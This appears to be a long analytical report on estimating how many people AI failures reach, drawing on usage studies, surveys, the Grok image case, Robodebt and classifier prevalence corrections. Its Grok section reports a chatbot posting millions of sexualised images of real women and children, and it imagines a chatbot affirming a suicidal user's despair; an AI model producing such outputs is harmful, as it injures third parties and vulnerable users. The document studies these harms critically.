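The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, from June 2026, reports shares of conversations but not the total number of users. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a single week in February, while the June edition (Anthropic, 2026) sampled some conversations every day. In the June data, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A fault in Claude's tax answers would therefore have reached about eight times as large a share of conversations that day, and a sample from February would not have shown this increase.

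The June edition also gives reason to doubt the conversation as a unit of exposure. When people wrote a blog post or article in the chat product or in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of prompt and reply. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Counting messages would assign the chat user 13 times as much exposure, even though the Claude Code user handed over more of the work and had fewer chances to notice a mistake.

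Findings about one company's users don't transfer easily to another's. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, and they contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study, in which 33% of work-related Claude conversations were about programming. Part of the gap arises because their figure covers all messages and Anthropic's covers only work. But all technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as code, made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025. Most of the gap therefore remains, and the most likely explanation is that the two products attract different people.

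### How conversations become categories

OpenAI's researchers fixed their categories in advance. Anthropic's tool Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, finds categories in the data instead. Suppose a tenant asks Claude how to dispute a rent increase. Clio handles the conversation in five steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and notes certain attributes, such as the topic and the language, with an instruction to omit private details. Here the topic might be "disputing a rent increase".
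2. The software turns that phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups phrases whose numbers are close together. The grouping method, *k*-means, assigns each phrase to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats.
3. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, perhaps "advice on tenancy disputes", and a further check removes any group whose summary contains private information.
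5. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad heading such as legal advice and work down to tenancy disputes.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can analyse 100,000 conversations for $48.81. They tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio works for common topics, but much weaker evidence that it works for rare ones. The researchers say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

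The privacy protections cause some of the blind spots. A failure that affects thirty people with a rare disease could disappear from the data at step 3. Similarly, in OpenAI's study, data on users' occupations was available only for groups of at least 100, so 99 anaesthetists would have been counted under a broader category such as medical professionals. These protections may become stricter. Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from data it was about to release. They failed, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic promises substantially higher minimum group sizes in future.

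The wording of a question can also produce a false finding. If an analyst asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions unless the model can answer "nothing notable". It withheld one set of results from a research group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading categories. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations.

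Outside researchers get the number of conversations in each category but not the number of people, which is the main limitation for estimating exposure. Clio also cannot show what happened after a conversation, so the tenant may have withheld rent on Claude's advice, asked a solicitor or forgotten about it.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

Surveys count people directly. Chatterji and colleagues cite one in which 28% of American adults said in late 2024 that they used ChatGPT. No company could calculate that figure from its logs alone, because it would have to know which accounts belong to the same person and which belong to American adults. A survey can also identify people who use several chatbots, while adding up company totals would count them several times.

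Surveys of users and logs of messages can seem to contradict each other even when both are right. In the survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than half of ChatGPT users said they discussed academic or scientific topics with it, and 47% said they used it for health and wellness advice. In OpenAI's logs, tutoring and teaching made up only a tenth of messages. If 1,000 users each send 26 messages in a week, a tenth of the total is 2,600 messages. Those could all come from 100 people who ask only for tutoring, or from all 1,000 users at two or three messages each. The share of messages is the same either way, but the number of people exposed to a fault in tutoring differs tenfold.

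Sampling several messages from each person helps, but not as much as one might expect. If a fraction *q* of someone's messages concern a topic, the chance that a random sample of *n* messages includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

One of OpenAI's samples included up to six messages per user. If a user devotes 5% of their messages to a topic, six messages have a 26% chance of including it. For part of its June report, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person, and 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of including a topic that comes up in 5% of a person's sessions. An analyst who counted only the people whose sampled messages or sessions included the topic would miss many who raise it occasionally, and they are just as exposed to a single dangerous answer as people who raise it often.

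Other differences come from the respondents. People forget, or don't know that the tool they used contained AI. Those who answer may also not be typical users. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Only 12% of these respondents were women, and the company had excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, so occasional users are missing. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for things other than managing. Estimating who is exposed therefore requires information about users that surveys collect, since logs classify only their tasks.

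Linking survey answers to logs, as Anthropic did, combines the strengths of both. OpenAI did the same for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), surveying users through a pop-up in ChatGPT and matching heavy users' answers to their activity. Only the provider can do this on its own platform, but outsiders can ask people to share their chat histories. A second study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) recruited participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. A script in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before upload. Complete histories let researchers count people instead of messages, without the company's permission. But people who do paid online tasks and are willing to share their chats are not representative of users in general.

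### The case for keeping usage data private

Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why providers withhold usage data. Conversations contain personal and business secrets, reading them can distress the people who do it, and there are far too many for anyone to read. Competitors could also learn about a company's customers from the data, so the company is under pressure to withhold it even when publishing it would serve the public.

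Clio removes the objections about distress and volume, since no person has to read anything. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold transcripts but a weak reason to withhold large totals. A monthly count of accounts by country and broad age group identifies nobody if the groups are big enough, and EU law already requires online platforms to publish user counts. Competition is probably the more important obstacle. It gives a company good reason to hide which industries its customers come from, but it is a less convincing reason to hide the number of users if the company already announces each milestone.

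In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that AI labs' own analyses often address the labs' questions instead of those of outside researchers. The company let groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. This finding is more useful for estimating exposure than most of what companies choose to publish, because it suggests how often people other than the user could be affected.

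The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but the company picked partners it already knew, ran the analyses itself and had the final say over which results to share with them. It removed or edited less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid spreading ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive, so the programme may stay small. Regularly publishing a table of user counts would cost far less than a research partnership and meet a more basic need.

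### What a deployer can count for itself

Most of these studies contain little information about organisations that deploy AI. OpenAI's 2025 study and its series on individual accounts exclude business, enterprise and education plans, and Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and developer-interface customers from the pilot. OpenAI tracks organisations in a separate series, Enterprise Signals, but by industry and business function. A hospital or university therefore can't confidently apply the published percentages to its own staff or students. It can usually examine its own logs instead, if it keeps them and has a lawful basis for doing so.

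Suppose a university gives 20,000 students an AI study assistant, which they open with their university login. From Monday morning to Wednesday noon, a faulty update makes it give the wrong deadline for requesting an exam extension. The logs record 31,000 messages from 6,400 students in that time. Of these messages, 900 were about extensions, and they came from 410 students. Those 410 students were directly exposed to the failure. They make up about 2% of the accounts and 6% of the active users.

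An outsider couldn't work out the figure of 410 from any published number. The university can, because it knows when the faulty version was running and can remove duplicates, since each login belongs to one student. It can also search for one specific question instead of relying on categories designed for users worldwide, and it can find a problem that affected only six people because it has no minimum group size. Its count will still miss students who asked on a friend's login. Its logs also leave out students who asked through a private chatbot account, but this fault wouldn't have reached them there.

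The university can also check which of the 410 students missed the real deadline, write to them and extend it.

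## Third parties: people affected without using the system

Third parties don't log in, so they can't be identified the way the university identified its 410 students. A count of users omits a tenant whom a landlord's software turns down and a woman whose photograph a stranger asks a chatbot to alter. To count people like these, an analyst has to start with the number of events, such as decisions or images, and estimate from it how many people were affected.

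### Five routes to third parties

Most harm to third parties arrives by one of five routes, and each has a different event to count:

| Route | Event to count | Conversion to distinct people |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | Decisions per year | Divide by decisions per person |
| Outputs that depict or describe people | Images or texts about real people | Multiply by people per output, divide by outputs per person |
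| AI-written messages and advice | Messages sent | Multiply by recipients per message, divide by messages per recipient |
| Machines in public places | Encounters with passers-by | Divide by encounters per person |
| Misuse by a user | Users who misuse the system | Multiply by targets per user, remove people targeted twice |

The first four conversions have the same form:

distinct people = events × people per event ÷ events per person

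The last term is an average over the people affected, and it depends on the period. The council with the housing-benefit assistant decides 1,800 applications a month, or 21,600 a year. If the average applicant applies 1.2 times a year, dividing 21,600 by 1.2 gives 18,000 applicants. Hardly anyone applies twice in the same month, so the divisor for a monthly estimate is close to 1.

When people use AI to write messages, the recipients can far outnumber the users. Suppose 2,000 letting agents each use AI to write 30 emails a week, and each email goes to 1.5 people on average. That makes 90,000 deliveries a week. If the average recipient gets three, the emails reach 30,000 people, 15 times the number of agents. Spoken advice is harder to trace. When a parent asks a chatbot how much medicine to give a child, the log records the question but doesn't count the child as a person affected, so only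 a survey could show how many people each answer affects.

Drone rules call bystanders "uninvolved" people. If a delivery robot passes 40 people an hour for 3,000 hours a year, it has 120,000 encounters. If each person meets it 60 times a year on average, those encounters involve 2,000 people. Encounters are the better unit for collision risk, much as safety statistics for driverless cars use miles. The operator would need the number of people to know how many to warn about a fault.

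People exposed through misuse are the hardest to count, because a provider knows only about the misusers it catches. In a fraud, everyone who receives the false message is exposed, though few of them lose money. An AI agent that acts on other organisations' websites can also affect people its user has never heard of.

The count of events per person is usually the least reliable number in these calculations, because it requires recognising when the same person has been affected more than once. A benefits agency can do this with its reference numbers, but an image generator has no equivalent.

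### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok then posted the result publicly. In late December 2025, huge numbers of users began asking for pictures of women and children with their clothes removed or replaced by bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. On 8 January X limited image requests on the site to paying users, and a week later it said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

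Conger and colleagues give two estimates of how many images were sexualised, one by their newspaper, the New York Times, and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The non-profit AI Forensics took a slightly earlier sample for its policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou studied the account after X introduced its restrictions, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026).

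| Study | Period | Material examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted that day | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
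| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb – 27 Mar | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests that Grok fulfilled | About 3%, or 1,526 |

CCDH's method was the simplest. It drew 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million, so each one represented roughly 231. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which CCDH scaled up to 3,002,712. The margin of sampling error is about 30,000 images either way, so the last few digits are not meaningful. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and scaled them up to more than 23,000. That estimate is proportionally much less precise because it rests on so few images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

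Definitions affect these estimates far more than chance does. The New York Times counted only women, using one AI model to find them and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH included men and children, and its definition of "sexualised" covered swimwear. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* warns that CCDH's figure may be too high, because the group did not look at the requests and couldn't tell whether a photograph was already sexual before Grok edited it. A holiday photo of someone in a bikini could have counted even if the user had asked only for a different background.

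CCDH's sample also did not show who had consented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring consent because they examined the requests. Their software flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. In 57 of these, the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture. The other 1,469 were probably non-consensual, but nobody could check.

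The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't measure the effect of X's restrictions, because the 3% covers only explicit requests and counts conversations instead of images. AI Forensics has better evidence: it found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire dropped from around half to below 10% by mid-January.

### From images to victims

*Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* concludes from these estimates that "perhaps millions were harmed". That could be true only if nearly every one of the estimated 3 million images showed a different person. Conger and colleagues mention a fake pornography website with 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 videos each. At that ratio, 3 million images would depict about 265,000 people. In AI Forensics' sample, about 1,200 images showed at least 350 public figures, or at most 3.4 images each. At 3.4 images each, 3 million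 images would depict roughly 880,000 people.

None of these ratios is reliable for Grok. The website may have concentrated on celebrities, but many of Grok's targets were probably ordinary users who appeared in only a few images, since 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok in AI Forensics' data were replies to other people's posts. The ratio from AI Forensics is unreliable because a small sample misses most repetition. If someone appears in ten of the 4.6 million images, a random sample of 20,000 has about a 4% chance of including that person at all, but less than a 0.1% chance of including them twice. Nearly everyone in the sample would seem to have been targeted once, even if the true average were ten.

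The remedy is to find out, for each sampled image *i*, how many images in the full collection show the same person. If that number is *n*ᵢ, the image counts as 1/*n*ᵢ of a person, and

distinct people = scaling factor × Σ 1/*n*ᵢ

If someone appears in ten images, each image counts as a tenth of a person, so they count once in total. Outsiders would need the full collection and a way to match faces, and matching faces would raise privacy problems. X could make a rougher count without matching faces, because it knows whose posts users were replying to when they asked for the images. This count would miss people whose photographs someone else had posted.

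The possible counts differ widely in Fontana and colleagues' data. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the conversations. About one conversation in seven had more than one target, so the researchers recorded 1,822 targets. Some people were targeted repeatedly (the two most frequently named celebrities each appeared in 28 conversations), so the number of distinct victims is below 1,822 by an unknown amount. The researchers classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but in a check, the model that assigned these roles was right only 52% of the time.

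The exposed population is everyone whose photograph a user could have given to Grok, which means almost anyone with a recognisable picture online, so even a perfect count of victims would not measure it. Some people were much more likely to be targeted than others. Women were 81% of the people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' sample, and 81% of the targets in a later sample by Fontana and colleagues appeared feminine. An image can also do harm for as long as it stays up. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended.

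### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a much easier case, because the government had a record of everyone it demanded money from. Between July 2015 and November 2019, an automated system searched for people who had been overpaid social security. It used only data matching and division, not machine learning. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period under review and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

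Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Averaging their income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight. The system would count $1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and could raise a debt unless the person proved otherwise.

The victims sued, and the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. The court's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) breaks the people in the class action down as follows:

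| Group | People (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Averaged debt, paid in full or in part | 381,000 |
| Averaged debt, nothing paid | 52,000 |
| Others who paid more than they owed | 13,000 |
| Debt calculated from payslips, bank statements or similar evidence | 202,000 |
| Total | 648,000 |

The right figure depends on which failure is being counted. If the failure is an unlawful demand for money, it affected 433,000 people (the first two groups), who faced claims of at least $1.763 billion. If it is the loss of money through such a demand, it affected 381,000, who paid about $751 million, or nearly $2,000 each. The other 202,000 people had no averaged debt when the court classified them, but some had sent in their payslips because the system had written to them, so the system burdened them too. The figure of "more than 500,000 victims" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the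 Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* falls between the court's totals.

None of these counts includes relatives. One mother told the court that her son had taken his own life after the government demanded repayment of a debt she says he did not owe. The counts also leave out everyone whose income the system checked without raising a debt. Those with uneven earnings were also exposed, because a different pattern of work could have produced a false debt.

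The department could have estimated the exposed population before it sent any letters. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and the department already had the fortnightly income that claimants had reported, so it could have counted those whose income varied. The court thought it should have been obvious to the officials and ministers in charge that many claimants did not have a steady wage.

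However, good records were not enough to stop the scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry, notes that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. The court's breakdown came out in 2021, too late to prevent the harm, though it could still help to distribute compensation.

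### What experts can judge

Few organisations have records as good as these, and many AI risks have no record of past harm. One alternative is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each of 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

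The experts rated users and "affected stakeholders", the survey's name for third parties, as the most vulnerable. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while developers were mostly at 3 or 4 and companies that supply computing power or data were mostly at 2. The experts agreed most about the extremes. The survey counted ratings as a consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median, with most of them on the median itself. Ratings met this test in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable".

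The result for third parties supports counting them, but it is less precise than it looks. The survey defined users as entities that "use or rely on" AI systems, which includes both a bank that screens loan applications with AI and a teenager who uses a chatbot. One expert objected that the bank is highly vulnerable to bias in such a system, but the person refused a loan is extremely vulnerable and is not the user. The expert wanted a separate category for people who receive an AI-enabled service. Without one, any respondent who thought of the rejected applicant as a user would have raised the rating for users instead of third parties.

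The ratings also combine exposure with sensitivity, meaning how much an actor would be harmed, and an exposure estimate has to keep the two separate. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as both together, and MIT's *Delphi findings*, the web page that presents the results, describes each rating as how "exposed or vulnerable" an actor is. A 5 could therefore mean that a risk would ruin a few thousand people or inconvenience most of the population, so multiplying a 5 by a failure rate would not give an expected number of injuries.

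Expert judgement can reasonably replace missing data on which groups to count first and how badly a failure would hurt them, but it can't replace the count itself. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point when they describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, something better evidence could settle. Their panel also had biases. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and experts rated only the risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 of them for each risk. In the case of Robodebt, a panel would have had to guess how many Australians it would reach, while the department could have looked this up.

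### When one user could harm everyone

Some kinds of misuse could make estimating exposure pointless. If a model could give one malicious person enough help to cause harm on a global scale, the exposed population would be everyone alive, about eight billion people, whether the model had 500 users or a billion. Because the estimate would be the same for every model this dangerous, it couldn't help anyone choose between them, and a small number of users would be no reassurance if one is enough to cause the harm. On this view, a provider should ignore exposure and consider only what the model can do.

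The argument is right that the size of the exposed population can't be used to rank such models, but it doesn't distinguish access, the number of people who could use the model to attempt the harm, from reach, the number of people a successful attempt could affect. Reach may be the same for both models, while access differs by a factor of two million.

Access matters because it affects how likely an attack is. If each person with access has the same small chance *q* of carrying out an attack in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack among *N* people is

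1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one user carries out an attack, is one in a billion. With 500 users, the chance of an attack is one in two million. With 100 million users it is almost 10%, and with a billion it is 63%. The number of users therefore strongly affects the chance of an attack, but it can't be used to estimate how many people an attack would reach.

This reply wrongly treats *q* as the same for everyone. In Fontana and colleagues' study, roughly 20,000 people had asked Grok for images, and the nine most active requesters accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. If a provider cuts its users from 100 million to one million at random, it removes about 99% of the risk. A cut of the same size removes much less if determined attackers get in anyway with false identities, and more if careful vetting keeps them out. Access is therefore better measured by the number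 of people who are both able and willing to do harm than by the total number of users. Once anyone can download a model and run it privately, the total is also unknown.

Reach can vary too. An attack on a regional power grid affects mainly the people who depend on that grid, whereas a contagious disease could spread to anyone. A model that could help someone attack the grid but not spread a disease therefore has a smaller reach than one that could help with both. If "could reach" included every imaginable chain of events, this distinction would be lost, because every model would count as exposing everyone. The analyst needs a threshold, as with earthquake shaking, and a sensible one would be evidence that the model gives an attacker substantial help.

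Nobody has a good estimate of *q*. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years, or 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates can't be divided among the users of any one model because they cover everything from state weapons programmes to lone individuals with off-the-shelf tools.

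If a provider opened such a model to 100 million subscribers after a trial with 500 vetted researchers, the number of people exposed would stay at eight billion. To decide whether to do this, the provider needs to know how many of the new subscribers would try to use the model for an attack, and how much it would help them. It can't learn the first from account records, but it can test the second before anyone subscribes.

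## Vulnerable groups: estimating small shares of a large population

A failure rarely hurts everyone it reaches equally. If a chatbot gives a careless answer about suicide, nearly all the danger falls on the few readers who were already considering it. To count them, an organisation has to define who belongs in the group and then measure a share of its users that may be as small as one in a thousand.

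### Groups and states

Rules that protect vulnerable people usually name groups, such as children, hospital patients or people with a particular diagnosis. Membership of these groups changes slowly, and someone often has a record of it. The alternative is to treat vulnerability as a state that depends on the person, the moment and the failure.

A 45-year-old accountant with no diagnosis might be talking to a companion chatbot at three in the morning, having hardly slept since his marriage ended on Monday. He is on no list of vulnerable groups, but if the chatbot agrees that nobody would miss him, he is in more danger than almost any other user. If it gives him the wrong time for a train, he loses twenty minutes. A month later, after some sleep and help from a friend, even the chatbot's agreement that nobody would miss him might do him little harm.

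Every list of vulnerable groups would include a confident 16-year-old who checks her chemistry homework with a chatbot. She is hardly vulnerable to a wrong answer about chemistry, because her teacher will mark the work. But she is vulnerable to sexual role play, and her own opinion of her maturity is poor evidence that she is safe from it.

Treating vulnerability as a state describes both of them better, but groups are much easier to count, and a deployer can count them before anything goes wrong. A state often shows only in what someone writes, and sometimes only gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until the system connects them with signs of distress in an earlier conversation. A deployer can reasonably use groups to set default safeguards and signs of a state to decide when to add more.

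Like user totals, the number of people in a given state, such as a crisis, depends on the period measured. Suppose 0.15% of users are in crisis in any given week. If they are the same people all year, the share in crisis at some point in the year is also 0.15%. If a completely different set of people is in crisis each week, it is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. If each crisis lasts four weeks and never recurs, it is about 2%. We can't tell from the weekly share alone which of these is right.

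### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The largest published count of users in such states is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company searched ChatGPT conversations for three kinds of warning sign and estimated how common each was. It gave only percentages, so the headcounts below are those percentages multiplied by a total number of users. The first uses the 900 million weekly users in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which came out four months after the percentages. The second uses the latest total of 1.2 billion.

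| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, if 900 million | Users, if 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since October 2025, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. The February and May 2026 updates gave no new shares, and the company has replaced the default model since the original estimates. Both columns also count each account as one person.

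The rows can't be added up, because some users show more than one sign. The total share of users affected is between 0.15%, if the overlap is complete, and 0.37%, if there is none. Among 900 million users, that is 1.35 million to 3.3 million. In the suicide row, the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, but the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so the number of users with any sign of suicidal thoughts is probably higher than the table shows.

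OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. It adds that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the result because the conversations are so rare. Later figures may not be comparable with these, so an apparent rise from 0.15% to 0.20% could come from a new definition.

The figures count detected signs, not diagnoses. A novelist drafting a paranoid character or a nurse describing a patient could produce text that looks like psychosis, while someone in real danger may talk only about work. A clinician would ask further questions, but software that counts signs can use only what the user typed. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. At that rate, the percentages imply only about four flagged messages per flagged user for psychosis or mania, and five for emotional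 attachment.

The figures roughly estimate the number of users for whom a bad answer could be dangerous, not the number ChatGPT has harmed. Some of these users would have had suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms even if chatbots had never existed, and ChatGPT may have persuaded some of them to get help. To estimate harm, an analyst would also need to know how often these users get bad answers and what happens to them afterwards.

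OpenAI's test results don't show how often users get bad answers. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. So we can't estimate the number of people affected by multiplying 1.35 million users by the remaining 9%, which would give about 120,000. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reports only that the rate of inadequate responses fell by about 65%. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and ten times as many people would be affected in the first case.

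### Classifier errors when a trait is rare

OpenAI can't ask hundreds of millions of people how they are, so it depends on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. A classifier can miss people who have a trait or flag people who don't. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it doesn't flag.

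Suppose 0.15% of users are in crisis, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, 1,500 are in crisis, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500, or about 1,000 people. In total it flags about 2,350 users, or 0.235%, and only 57% of the flags are right. If specificity is 99.5% instead, the false alarms rise to about 5,000. The classifier then flags 0.63% of users, and 21% of the flags are right.

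In this case, even a test with 99.5% specificity makes the trait look four times as common as it is. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

Epidemiologists correct for both errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If *p* is the true prevalence, the share of people flagged, *a*, consists of the people correctly flagged and the false alarms:

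*a* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*a* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 0.235% flagged, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, this is 0.00135 ÷ 0.899, which returns the true figure of 0.15%. But the analyst has to know the specificity very precisely. The next table keeps the flagged share at 0.235% and changes only the specificity that the analyst assumes:

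| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | People among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.21% | 1.85 million |
| 99.9% | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| 99.8% | 0.04% | 350,000 |
| 99.75% | Below zero | Impossible |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed specificity removes about a million people from the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimated share only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

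OpenAI hasn't published either error rate for these estimates or said whether it corrected the estimates for classifier errors. If its 0.15% for suicidal planning is the share of users flagged, and the classifier has the error rates in the example, the true share is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people instead of 1.35 million. If the 0.07% for psychosis is also an uncorrected share, that classifier's specificity must be at least about 99.93%, because false alarms can't exceed the total number of flags. Even with specificity that high, anywhere from none to all of the flags could be false.

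Measuring specificity directly takes a very large sample. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, a company would need about 96,000 users known not to have the trait. Having clinicians review some of the flagged users takes a much smaller sample. If 57% of 1,000 reviewed flags are correct, the company can multiply 0.235% by 57% and divide by the sensitivity, which again gives about 0.15%. The sampling error on the 57% is only about three percentage points.

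The review doesn't show whom the classifier missed. In the example it misses 150 people per million, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include one or two of them. Clinicians may also disagree about who belongs in the category. In a related task, OpenAI's experts judged whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

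### Teenagers

Age should be easier to measure than distress because it doesn't change from hour to hour. But a provider normally knows only the age a user entered. OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping.

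These percentages can still describe a lot of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, puts the number of under-18s on ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, and 2% of that is two million. The average is also of little use for estimating a harm that builds up over time, such as emotional dependence. If 2% of teenagers did spend three hours on ChatGPT every day, they would account for 3.6 minutes of the 15-minute average. The news report doesn't give the period over which OpenAI counted the long sessions, so it isn't clear whether they are a habit or a one-off.

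The company also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. It presented this as evidence that the reminders work, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those users would have stopped anyway.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 about their use of AI. Those who had used it the day before had spent about an hour on it, according to *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). OpenAI's average of 15 minutes may include days without any use, in which case the two figures are compatible if the average teenager uses a chatbot one day in four. The figures may also differ because the survey covered every AI product and relied on young people's memory.

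The survey's most useful result is about children under 13, whom the most popular chatbots do not allow as users. It found that 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one, and 26% of children aged 9 to 12 did so at least weekly. Roughly 16 million Americans are aged 9 to 12, so about four million of them use AI every week. Many probably use a parent's account or gave a false date of birth, so an analyst who relied on the ages in company records would count them as adults or miss them.

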